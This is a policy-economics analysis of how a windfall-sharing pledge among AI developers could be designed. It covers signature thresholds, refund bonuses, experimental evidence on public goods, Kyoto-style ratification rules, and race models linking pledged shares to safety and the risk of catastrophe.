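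A very large bonus could make willing developers want the pledge to fail. If the bonus were 3, a signatory would gain more from failure than the 2 it gains from success, so it would have a reason to talk its rivals out of signing. Cason and colleagues kept the bonus in their model below the return on a good project, to rule out people who invest only to collect it.

Timing is a further problem if developers can see signatures as they arrive. Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding*, showed that when early and late contributors get the same bonus, everyone has a reason to wait until the deadline, and the last-minute rush may fall short of the target. They proposed paying more to those who commit early.

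### What happens in the laboratory

Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) compared groups with and without a money-back guarantee and found that the guarantee raised contributions. Cadsby and Maynes (1999) found that the guarantee helped most when the threshold was high. Croson and Marks (2000) found that groups did better when the good was worth more relative to its cost.

But Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, found much less encouraging results when subjects played only once. Coordination often failed, and the thresholds the experimenters imposed were "ineffective at best and often counterproductive" across a range of threshold levels and refund rates. Most experiments let groups play many times, but developers may get only one or two attempts at a pledge.

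The most detailed evidence on bonuses comes from Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*. They put students at Purdue University into groups of ten, and each group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. The project was worth between 20 and 100 experimental dollars to each student, and students knew only their own value. They could contribute as often as they liked and see the running total. If the group fell short, everyone got their money back, and in some versions they also received a bonus of 20% of what they had offered.

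| Rule | Projects funded | Success rate | Average shortfall when a project failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 74 of 170 | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund and 20% bonus at any time | 133 of 220 | 60.5% | 29 |
| Refund and 20% bonus in the first minute only | 154 of 230 | 67.0% | 50 |

Every project was worth at least 469 to its group, so all of them deserved funding. When contributors were offered only a refund, groups still failed to fund the project more than half the time. Bagnoli and Lipman's theorem implies that they should have succeeded, but it assumes that people know one another's values, and these students didn't.

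The bonuses raised the success rate by 17 to 24 percentage points, far more than the two points in the five-developer example. How projects failed helps explain the difference. In failed projects, 22% of students contributed nothing when offered only a refund, compared with about 8% when offered a bonus. The failed refund-only projects also missed the target by a wide margin. Many groups without a bonus seem to have moved towards the equilibrium in which people give up, which a bonus ought to remove.

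Limiting the bonus to the first minute cut the average payment per project from 21 to 13 experimental dollars. The difference in success rates between the two kinds of bonus was too small to rule out chance. Students also kept contributing after the first minute, when they could no longer earn a bonus, which suggests that a good start encouraged them to continue.

The design most like a pledge paid a fixed bonus to everyone who offered at least 30 experimental dollars. Groups succeeded 50% of the time with a bonus of 3 and 63% of the time with a bonus of 6, though Cason and colleagues tested each bonus on only four groups. The size of the bonus therefore seems to matter more to real people than theory predicts. An earlier experiment, reported in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017), also found that people responded to bonuses as predicted but deviated from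 the theory in systematic ways.

The experiment in *Signaling Quality* is closer to a pledge among very few firms, because each project had two investors and needed both. Each investor could put $1 into a project of unknown quality or take a safe return. In one version, the computer offered $1 bonuses at random, so investors could not infer a project's quality from a bonus. Investors with no warning that a project was bad backed it 59% of the time with a bonus and 25% of the time without one. Because both had to invest, only 25% of projects with a bonus went ahead, and 6% of those without one.

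But those who invested in projects with a random bonus ended up with $1.99 on average, when refusing would have guaranteed them $2.50. Part of the bonus's success therefore came from mistakes that a company with a finance department might not make.

When the entrepreneurs could choose whether to offer a bonus, they offered one for 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones, so investors could take an offer as a sign that the project was good. Good projects succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 18% when bonuses were assigned at random. A sponsor that had sounded out the developers in private might similarly reassure them all by putting its own money at risk.

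### From students to a handful of firms

In the 2021 crowdfunding experiment, the target of 300 experimental dollars was worth $6, or 60 cents per student. A developer would be deciding about billions, and its board would probably take months and hire advisers. That should reduce careless mistakes, but it could also make the developer more cautious, and caution keeps people in the equilibrium where nobody signs.

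The experimenters also set each project's value high enough to make it worth funding. Their results are therefore evidence about whether people who would gain from a common project manage to act together, but not about whether a pledge is worth more to a developer than it costs. If a pledge is not worth more than it costs, no refund or bonus will produce a lasting agreement.

Unlike ten strangers at computer screens, five firms can also talk to each other, within the limits of antitrust law, and agree on who will sign. This makes it easier to reach the equilibrium in which exactly three sign. But the firms can also bargain over who signs, and in the five-developer example each would rather free-ride, because a free rider gains 3 and a signatory gains only 2.

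Suppose the developers announce their decisions one after another and can't change them. The first two will refuse, because they can see that the last three will then have to sign or lose the pledge. Each developer therefore wants to be among the first to rule out signing, in a way that its rivals believe. The students couldn't do this, but a company could, by promising its investors that it will never give away its profits. If three of the five made that promise, the pledge would fail even though all of them would have gained from it.

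## How to choose the number of signatures required

Requiring every developer to sign prevents free riding but lets a single refusal block the pledge. If only three of five must sign, the pledge can take effect despite two refusals, but in the earlier example each free rider then gains 3 and each signatory only 2.

That comparison assumes that three signatures produce the whole benefit. But donations rise with each signatory, so suppose instead that every signature is worth 0.6 to each of the five developers and still costs the signatory 1. Five signatures then produce the same benefit of 3 as before. Without a contract, nobody would sign, because a signature returns only 0.6 to the developer that signs. With a contract, developers have a reason to sign only until they reach the threshold.

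| Signatures required | Gain to each signatory | Gain to each developer that stays out | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | nobody stays out | 10 |

Developers that stay out always get 1 more than those that sign. But with a threshold of three, even the free riders get less than they would under unanimity. With a threshold of four, the one outsider gets 2.4, more than it would under unanimity, but a developer equally likely to be any of the five can expect only 1.6. Developers that don't yet know who will be left out should therefore prefer unanimity, provided they expect everyone to sign.

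A holdout can exploit that preference. Under unanimity, one refusal costs the other four developers 2 each, or about $25 billion in total. They would rather concede part of that than lose the pledge, so a developer that is willing to sign may pretend otherwise to get a smaller pledged share or a say in where the money goes. With a threshold of four, its refusal would cost the others only 0.6 each, or $7.6 billion in total, so it would have much less bargaining power.

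### Treaties that bind only after enough countries ratify

Countries negotiating environmental treaties face the same choice, because no court can make them join. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies which treaties could survive without outside enforcement. The usual test, which economists first developed for cartels, is that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

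The standard model shows how restrictive these conditions are. Suppose each of ten countries gains 2 from every unit of pollution that anyone cuts, and cutting q units costs a country q². A country acting alone cuts one unit. Treaty members also consider one another's benefits, so each cuts as many units as there are members.

| Members | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
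| None | no members | 19 |
| 2 | 20 | 23 |
| 3 | 23 | 31 |
| 4 | 28 | 43 |
| 9 | 83 | 163 |
| 10 | 100 | no outsiders |

A treaty with three members is stable. A member that left would still get 23, and an outsider that joined would fall from 31 to 28. A treaty with all ten countries would give each of them 100, but it would be unstable, because a country that left would get 163. The other nine would only reduce their cuts from ten units each to nine.

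A clause that cancels the treaty unless all ten belong to it reduces the leaver's payoff from 163 to 19. A minimum can therefore keep members in a group they would otherwise leave, but only if the treaty lapses when membership falls below that minimum. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes regional agreements on plant protection that end automatically if membership falls too low. A pledge that developers can leave needs a similar clause, because a threshold that applies only at the start doesn't discourage them from leaving later.

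*Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models countries that choose the minimum themselves before deciding whether to sign. In the model, countries adopt a binding minimum even though some of them then stay out. The five-developer table suggests why a future free rider would support such a clause. A developer that is sure of staying out gains 1.8 if three others sign and 2.4 if four do, so it wants the highest minimum that its rivals can meet without it.

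### What people do when others can stay out

Laboratory subjects often refuse to accept a free rider, though in theory they should if they still come out ahead. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl put students into groups of four for 20 rounds. Each student had 20 points per round, and each point put into a common fund gave everyone in the group 0.4 points. Before contributing, students could volunteer for an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered, and any one of them could veto the organisation.

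When three students formed an organisation, each member ended up with 23.3 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, but a fourth student who kept everything ended up with 44. Groups with exactly three volunteers formed the organisation only 23% of the time, compared with 69% when all four volunteered, rising to 94% in the last five rounds. As a result, 83% of the organisations that formed included everyone. The share was still 68% when the fund paid 0.65 per point, so that even two members could profit.

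In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), groups of six students voted on the minimum number of members before deciding whether to join. When every contribution was valuable, groups chose a minimum of six in 72% of rounds, and then met it 95% of the time. In other sessions, contributions beyond the third added nothing, so a minimum of three was best. Groups chose three about half the time but then failed to reach it in 31 of 59 attempts. In the version with equal payoffs, each member of a three-person agreement would have earned 13.5 and each free rider 23.5. If the agreement failed, everyone earned 10. Each student could see whether their own refusal would make the agreement fail. In 18 of the 31 failures, the student whose refusal did so had voted for a minimum of three.

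Both teams attribute these refusals to a dislike of unequal payoffs. But the groups stayed together for 20 rounds, so a student might also have refused in order to push the free rider into joining in the next round. Developers that expect to negotiate only once would have less reason to do that. Their boards might still find it hard to explain to shareholders why a rival should keep its whole windfall.

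*Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) gives the most direct comparison of thresholds. Its experiment also used groups of four with 20 points each and a return of 0.4, and each group played ten rounds under one of three rules.

| Members required | Rounds in which an agreement formed | Average contribution (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 57% | 13.6 |
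| Three of four | 44% | 9.3 |
| All four, then three if that failed | 53% | 12.4 |

Lowering the threshold did not produce more agreements. The differences in how often agreements formed could be due to chance, but contributions were clearly lower when three members were enough from the start. Students were less willing to join when they could hope that three others would, which cancelled out the advantage of needing fewer members. Still, they sometimes accepted a free rider, since three-member agreements formed in 35% of rounds under the three-of-four rule.

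The fallback did almost as well as strict unanimity, so it is attractive to drafters who fear a single holdout. But groups that had just failed to get all four members were less likely to form an agreement than groups that had needed only three from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that students took the failure as a sign that someone meant to free-ride.

All these experiments support unanimity, but under conditions that suit it, since the groups were small and every member gained if everyone joined. If one developer would lose by signing, a unanimity rule fails, however fair-minded the others are.

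Asking everyone for less may not win over such a developer. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) tested this approach in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, using groups of ten and the standard model's payoffs. Halving the members' obligations should have doubled the size of a stable coalition from three to six, but the average coalition had 3.2 members, compared with 3.5 under full obligations. The average rose to 5.1 when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all. This suggests that developers may care more about having a say in the pledged share than about a drafter's offer to reduce it, although under this rule the most reluctant signatory sets the terms.

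### When nobody knows how many developers matter

The contract can state exactly how many signatures it needs, but nobody knows how many developers have to sign before the race becomes safer. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) showed that this kind of uncertainty can destroy cooperation. Groups of ten students had to buy 150 poker chips between them or lose €15 each. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and everyone in the group received €0.05 for every chip bought. Before buying, the students announced how much they intended to contribute.

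When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups reached it. Ten of those 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten reached the threshold. In another 20 groups, students knew only that the threshold would be between 100 and 200 chips. These groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average. Sixteen of them were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it.

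The difference comes from how much one more chip is worth to the student who buys it. In a group that has just reached a known threshold of 150, a student who held back one chip would save €1 and lose €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of losing the €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student. With the €0.05 payment, the student gets back €0.20 for €1, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group.

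If the range were narrower than about 16 chips, an expensive chip would pay for itself. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predict such a dividing line, with cooperation succeeding when uncertainty is small and failing when it is large. Developers may face an even harder problem because they have no agreed odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that groups did especially badly when they didn't even know the probabilities.

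A contract can prevent this collapse. Suppose there are ten developers, and the pledge makes the race safer only if enough of them sign. The number needed is equally likely to be anything from five to ten. As before, success is worth 3 to each developer, and signing costs 1. If developers signed one by one without a contract, each signature from the fifth onwards would raise the chance of success by a sixth. That is worth 0.5 to the developer who signs, which is less than the cost, so nobody would sign.

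If the contract requires eight signatures and seven others have signed, the eighth developer is choosing between no pledge and a pledge with a two-thirds chance of working, which is worth 2. It therefore gains 1 by signing. The remaining uncertainty is about how much good the pledge will do once it is in force. This is more like uncertainty about the loss, which did no harm in the experiment, than uncertainty about the threshold.

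The contract must still require enough signatures for each signatory to gain. In this example, signatories would lose with a threshold of five and break even with six, while a threshold of ten would give each developer a gain of 2. Drafters who are unsure how many rivals matter should therefore lean towards a higher number. They can't rely on extra developers to join later, because once eight have signed, a ninth would again lose more by signing than it gained.

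### Kyoto's two conditions

Requiring a number of signatures doesn't specify who must sign. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, dealt with this by combining a count of countries with a measure of their emissions. Under Article 25, the treaty would take effect 90 days after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

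The 55-country requirement was easy to meet. Fiji and Antigua and Barbuda ratified in 1998, and each counted as much towards it as Germany did. Iceland became the 55th country in May 2002, according to Cliffipedia's *List of parties to the Kyoto Protocol*. The European Union and Japan ratified within the next two weeks, and Canada ratified in December. But the emissions condition held up the treaty until Russia ratified in November 2004.

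The treaty could originally have taken effect without Russia, which had 17% of the emissions, if all the other industrialised countries had joined. But the United States withdrew its support in 2001, which gave Russia a veto. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* explains that the treaty could not then take effect without Russia.

The countries still deciding had a strong bargaining position. According to the United Nations legal history of the treaty, detailed rules agreed at Marrakesh in November 2001 led to the later ratifications. Those rules almost doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the treaty six months later. The emissions condition ensured that the treaty covered a large part of the problem,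 but it also let the last large country to ratify ask for the most.

Kyoto's conditions governed only its start. Canada later withdrew, and the treaty remained in force.

### Counting developers by size

A pledge could weight signatures by each developer's share of computing power or revenue. Ideally the weights would match the developers' chances of earning the windfall, which in the earlier example were 40%, 25%, 15%, 15% and 5%. The table compares four rules, assuming these percentages.

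| Rule | Developers that can block the pledge alone | Lowest coverage at which it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Four of five signatures | none | 60% |
| Signatories hold 55% of the weight | none | 55% |
| Signatories hold 75% of the weight | the front-runner | 75% |
| All five signatures | all of them | 100% |

With a 55% rule, the front-runner and one developer with 15% would be enough to bring the pledge into force. If the front-runner refused, the other four would hold 60%, so the developer with 25% and the two with 15% would each gain a veto, as Russia did when the United States withdrew.

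A 75% rule guarantees more coverage but gives a permanent veto to the front-runner, which also has the highest expected cost. Drafters should accept this only if a pledge without the front-runner would be worth little. Otherwise, requiring four signatures and 55% of the weight would let the pledge take effect even if the front-runner refuses, while preventing two developers from bringing it into force alone.

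The choice of measure matters as much as the percentage. Computing power is closer to what a developer needs to win the race, but companies rent it from one another, so the contract has to specify whether the weight goes to the owner or the user. Revenue is easier to check because listed companies publish audited figures, but the contract would have to count only revenue from AI, or companies that earn most of their money from advertising or online shopping would get far too much weight. Revenue could also give too little weight to a developer that earns little today because it uses its computing power for research instead of serving customers.

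Drafters also have to choose when to measure each developer's share. Kyoto used 1990 emissions, so Russia's weight reflected the size of its industry before the Soviet collapse. A fixed date prevents developers from adjusting their figures to gain or lose a veto. But developers' relative positions can change within months, so if a pledge took three years to collect its signatures, its weights might be out of date by the time it took effect. Measuring shares shortly before the signing deadline would reduce this problem.

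### Developers outside the pledge

Every threshold requires a list of developers to count, and it is hard to decide whether that list should include Chinese developers, who might need their government's approval to join a pledge designed abroad. If a unanimity rule includes them, the Chinese government could block the pledge. If the list leaves them out, the pledge won't cover their windfalls even if every listed developer signs. Suppose Chinese developers have a 20% chance of earning any windfall and the five signatories share the other 80%. Expected donations then fall from $15.9 billion to $12.7 billion. Each signatory's expected cost also falls by a fifth, so the ratio of donations to cost stays the same. The effect on safety could shrink by much more than a fifth if the signatories still felt they had to race against China.

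Their absence might also discourage others from signing. Kosfeld and colleagues note that after the United States left Kyoto, Australia's environment minister doubted that the treaty could succeed without it. Australia did not ratify until December 2007. Developers in each country could instead have their own pledge, with neither pledge binding until both are in force. Each group could then sign under its own law, but the arrangement would amount to a unanimity rule with two members, so either side could block it.

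Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create the opposite problem. They may have little chance of a windfall from these models, so signing costs them little and adds little to expected donations. Yet each would count as a full signatory, and could carry a lot of weight if the pledge weighted developers by computing power. Three such companies could bring a three-of-five pledge into force with very low coverage. Weighting by AI revenue would help. But a cloud company could still earn the windfall by running a model that someone else had released, so the pledge should cover companies that sell AI services as well as those that train models.

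Firms that don't exist yet can't sign. A contract that names five developers would stay in force if a sixth overtook them, but the sixth would owe nothing. A contract that requires every competitor to have signed, like the one Bova and colleagues modelled, would lapse as soon as an unsigned start-up counted as a competitor. Signatories might welcome a lapse if a payment were approaching, and a signatory's investors could fund such a start-up to trigger it.

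Kyoto let countries join after it had taken effect, and a pledge could do the same for new firms. They would have little reason to join a pledge that was already in force without them, but drafters could create one by testing coverage again each year. Suppose the signatories start with 95% coverage and a new firm then takes a 30% chance of the windfall. Coverage falls to 66.5%, so a pledge that needed 75% would lapse unless the new firm joined. Being pivotal would give the firm a reason to join, but also the same power to demand concessions as any other holdout.

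## How to add the race to the calculation

In the earlier examples, the pledge had a fixed benefit, such as 3 for each of five developers. In a race, the benefit depends on how much more carefully developers behave after signing, so we have to calculate it from a model of the race.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on the subject builds on. Each of n developers has a capability, c, which is how quickly it could build a transformative AI if it took no precautions. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each developer then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the developer down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the highest score wins.

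The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the first system counts. A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's system works, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0.5, a rival's success is worth half as much to a developer as its own.

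Suppose there are two developers and both know that one leads by Δ = 0.2. The leader would like to take every precaution (a safety of 1), since a disaster would leave it with nothing. But the follower could then win by choosing a safety slightly below 0.8. It would do so, because its payoff would be almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it let the leader win. The leader therefore has to be less careful to stay ahead.

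How much less depends on when overtaking stops being worthwhile. If the leader's safety is s, the follower has to go just below s − Δ to win, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. Staying behind gives it (1 − e)s. It stays behind if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety that keeps the follower from overtaking, which is Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is larger than e. Here it is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The leader wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster, which is more risk than either of them wanted. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2.

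A developer that doesn't yet know anyone's capability has to average over all the possible leads. When μ is at least as large as e, Armstrong and colleagues give the average chance of disaster as

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

For two developers with μ = 2 and e = 0.5, this is 23%. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.77 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5), or 0.58.

### What a pledge changes

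Bova and colleagues add two numbers to this model: the pledged share, τ, and *donation enmity*, e_wc. Donation enmity measures how much a developer dislikes the windfall going to the pledge's causes, on the same scale as enmity towards rivals. At e_wc = 0.4, a developer values a donated windfall 60% as much as one it keeps.

If the winner's system works, the winner now gets 1 − τe_wc instead of 1. A loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − e_wc), because it sees part of the windfall go to the causes and the rest stay with its rival. We can then repeat the calculation of when overtaking pays. The leader's safety becomes Δ/(λe), where

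λ = (1 − τ)/(1 − τe_wc).

The pledge therefore has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. With a pledged share of one half and a donation enmity of 0.4, λ is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Enmity of 0.5 then has the same effect as enmity of about 0.31, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64.

If developers consider the donations as bad as a disaster, e_wc is 1, so λ is also 1 and safety doesn't change. In this model, the race becomes safer only because the loser gets something it values, not because the winner gives up money.

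A full pledge, with τ = 1, gives the winner and losers the same payoff of 1 − e_wc. Nobody then has a reason to cut corners to win, so the winner takes every precaution. Under a unanimity rule, each developer signs if 1 − e_wc is at least as large as its expected payoff with no pledge. With two developers, that expected payoff is 0.58, so they accept a full pledge if the donation enmity, e_wc, is at most about 0.42. With five, the expected payoff falls to 0.33 and the limit rises to about 0.67.

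Bova and colleagues call the range of acceptable pledges surprisingly large. A limit of 0.42 means that a developer has to value a donated windfall at least 58% as highly as one it keeps, on a scale where disaster counts as zero. This is less demanding than it sounds, because a company that gave away its whole windfall would still have its ordinary business, which a disaster would have destroyed. The more a company has to lose apart from the windfall, the lower its donation enmity.

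A weaker pledge can be harder to accept. At a donation enmity of 0.4, the two developers expect 0.578 with no pledge, 0.575 if they pledge half and 0.600 if they pledge everything. With the half pledge, they give up some of the windfall but still face some pressure to race. Halving the pledged share to attract reluctant developers could therefore make them less likely to join.

### Why danger makes developers more willing

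The table shows how the limit changes when the race becomes more dangerous. We calculated it from the formulas above.

| Race | Chance of disaster without a pledge | Expected payoff without a pledge | Highest donation enmity at which developers accept a full pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Capabilities closer together (μ = 1) | 42% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
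| Five developers | 45% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| A rival's win as bad as disaster (e = 1) | 42% | 0.29 | 0.71 |

A full pledge gives a developer 1 − e_wc, however dangerous the race would have been. Racing gets worse for developers as the danger grows, so they will give up more to avoid it. With five developers, or with capabilities closer together, the limit on e_wc is higher than their enmity of 0.5, so they would accept a full pledge even if they preferred to see a rival keep the windfall.

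Danger is one reason five developers would accept a pledge more readily than two. Another is that each one's chance of winning falls from 50% to 20%, so it has less to give away. Even in a race with no risk of disaster, two developers would accept a full pledge up to a donation enmity of 0.25, and five would accept one up to 0.40. They would be insuring one another against losing, as the forum reader who proposed a "good cartel" suggested.

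The calculation depends on how dangerous the developers believe the race to be. A developer that is confident in its own precautions, and in its rivals', will behave as if its limit were 0.25, even if outsiders think the chance of disaster is much higher. Bova and colleagues also advise governments not to make the race more dangerous in order to get signatures, because the pledge might fail and leave everyone worse off.

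### When only some developers sign

Whether a unanimity rule is necessary depends on what would happen if developers could bind themselves individually. Bova and colleagues don't model this, so the extension below is our own.

We return to two developers with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, and assume a pledged share of one half. Let w be the follower's payoff from a successful win of its own, and l its payoff from a successful win by the leader. If the follower signs, w falls from 1 to 1 − τe_wc. If the leader signs, l changes from 0.5 to the loser's payoff under the pledge. By the same reasoning as before, the leader's safety is wΔ/(w − l). A donation enmity of 0.4 gives the following results.

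| Who signs | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 0.512 | 0.352 |
| Leader only | 0.44 | 0.356 | 0.244 |
| Follower only | 0.53 | 0.533 | 0.267 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

The leader refuses to sign an unconditional pledge. If the follower has signed, refusing gives the leader 0.533 instead of 0.512, and if the follower hasn't, it gives 0.400 instead of 0.356. But the leader accepts a pledge that binds it only if both sign, because 0.512 is better than the 0.400 it would get without a pledge. The follower prefers to sign in every case.

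The follower's signature does more for safety than the leader's, because the follower's temptation to overtake limits the leader's safety, and a follower that has promised to give away half its winnings is less tempted. But the follower's signature alone raises no money, because in this model the leader always wins. A real follower has some chance of winning, and its investors are paying for that chance, so they may be less happy for it to sign alone.

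The follower's willingness to sign alone also weakens the condition. If the leader expects the follower to sign alone, it will let the unanimous pledge fail, because it then gets 0.533 instead of 0.512. The follower therefore has to convince the leader that it won't sign alone, or it will get 0.267 instead of 0.352.

At a donation enmity of 0.2, the pledge doesn't need a condition. The leader does better by signing whether the follower has signed (0.648, against 0.450 for refusing) or hasn't (0.514, against 0.400 for refusing). The follower also does better by signing whatever the leader does, so both sign.

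With these numbers, the condition therefore affects who signs only when donation enmity is between about 0.38 and 0.59. In that range, the leader will sign only if its signature depends on the follower's. Below it, both developers sign without the condition, and above it, the leader refuses even a unanimous pledge. Drafters can move developers out of the middle range by choosing causes that the developers value more, which may be easier than getting everyone to sign at once.

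Whether the developers need a condition also depends on when they sign. Suppose they expect a gap of 0.2 but don't know which of them will lead. At a donation enmity of 0.4, if the other has signed, each can expect 0.432 by signing and 0.389 by refusing. If the other hasn't signed, each can expect 0.311 by signing and 0.300 by refusing. Both therefore sign without a condition. Once they learn their positions, the leader needs one. The next section covers what else changes at that point.

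A pledged share of one half is also larger than any share O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. Their schedule would take only 7.9% of a $2 trillion profit. If both developers signed at 7.9%, the leader's safety would rise only from 0.40 to 0.42, so the schedule would barely slow this race, although it could raise a great deal of money.

### If the losers stay in business

The model has one winner, and Bova and colleagues left races with several winners to future research. In practice, a developer that comes second may still have a large business. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that each keep a business of equal value, B, unless there is a catastrophe, and that also compete for a prize worth three times as much. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, and one that arrives a year ahead of two rivals who are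 level with each other wins it 55% of the time.

In Gan's main example, racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates its own engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power they put into research would extend the 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to 6%. These figures illustrate a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example and treats it as the top of a range that starts at 25%.

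We can add a pledge to this model, which doesn't include one. The pressure to race depends on the prize as a share of everything the developers have at stake. If all three promised to give away two-thirds of the prize, and cared nothing for the causes that would receive the money, that share would fall from a half to a quarter. Halving the share has the same effect as making the contest half as sensitive to speed, a case Gan calculated. The race would take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%.

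The pledge would cut each developer's expected stake by a third, from 2B to 1.33B. But the developer's chance of keeping that stake would rise from 25% to 51%, so it would gain by signing. If the initial chance of catastrophe were only 25%, a developer could expect 1.5B without the pledge and 1.33B with it, even if the pledge removed all the risk. It would then sign only if it valued the donations. So in this model too, developers are more willing to sign when the danger is greater.

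In the earlier model, shrinking the prize did nothing when developers didn't value the donations. Here it reduces risk because the developers have a business to lose. A pledge should therefore reduce risk more in a race between profitable companies than in one between start-ups that can succeed only by winning.

A pledge can't remove all the pressure to race, because it affects only the contest for the prize. Gan finds that developers also race because each counts only its own share of the damage its speed may cause. Averaged over two ways of doing the calculation, the contest for the prize explains 65% of the extra risk from racing if the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%.

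*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more hopeful. In its model, rivals that share the gains equally have no reason to deploy their systems before an assessment of the risks would justify it. The paper suggests sharing the gains through a windfall clause, but such a clause gives the money to the public, not to the losing developer. The result therefore applies to windfall clauses only to the extent that the loser values the donations, so donation enmity matters here too.

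The race may also continue after somebody wins. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a loser might still build its own system. The winner's precautions alone would then no longer determine how much risk everyone faces, so a pledge that made the winner more careful would protect people less.

A model with a single decision leaves out how developers respond to one another during a race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms earn profits, which they lose if there is a disaster. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and they hold back without any agreement. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

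In this model, two evenly matched firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if the risk of disaster is high enough relative to the growth in their profits. Suppose racing makes profits grow by 40% a year and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Both firms then do better by holding back if racing carries a disaster risk of at least 20% a year. If a pledge halved the growth in the profits they kept, that threshold would fall to 10%. A pledge may therefore matter most at moderate levels of risk, where firms could either race or hold back. At very high levels, they may be willing to sign but have little need to, because they already do better by holding back.

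### How much each developer fears disaster

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for every developer and that a rival's win is never worse than a disaster. Roussel and colleagues, who write about countries rather than companies, let the harm from a disaster exceed the value of winning. This is equivalent to lowering enmity in the earlier model, although they present it as a departure from that model. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −4. Losing is then one-fifth of the way from winning to disaster, so enmity, e, is 0.2. With a lead of 0.2, the leader takes every precaution, so a pledge adds nothing to safety.

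Developers that sincerely believe they might cause human extinction should therefore have low enmity and feel little pressure to race. If they race anyway, they may think a disaster is unlikely whatever they do, or that a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster. A pledge does more to address the second belief than the first, because it changes what happens to a rival's winnings.

The assumption that everyone fears disaster equally matters more. Only the follower's enmity appears in the limit on the leader's safety, so one reckless follower can set the level of risk for everyone. If the follower thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, its enmity is 1, and the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2 however much the leader fears a disaster.

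Such a follower may still gain by signing, because without a pledge it gets nothing from the leader's victory. If both developers pledge half the windfall and have a donation enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety rises from 0.20 to 0.32, its payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.26, and the follower's payoff rises from 0 to 0.10. The chance of disaster is still 68%.

Roussel and colleagues also describe a case where the front-runner pauses because it fears disaster while the laggard keeps racing. In their model, luck plays a part and the laggard sometimes wins. A pledge that the laggard hasn't signed would then leave out the developer most likely to win by cutting corners.

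We can use their formula to see how a pledge affects the decision to pause. Suppose two evenly matched rivals are in a winner-takes-all race, where racing carries a 15% risk of disaster and a modest lead decides the winner. If one rival pauses, the other should pause too only if a disaster would be worse than losing by at least 1.6 times the value of winning. If both had pledged half their windfall, with a donation enmity of 0.4, this threshold would drop to 0.5 times the value of winning.

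### Safety and windfalls outside the race

In the race model, a developer can increase safety only by slowing down. Real developers can also spend money on safety research, and some precautions may not slow them down at all. The more safety they can get in these ways, the less the race matters and the less a pledge adds.

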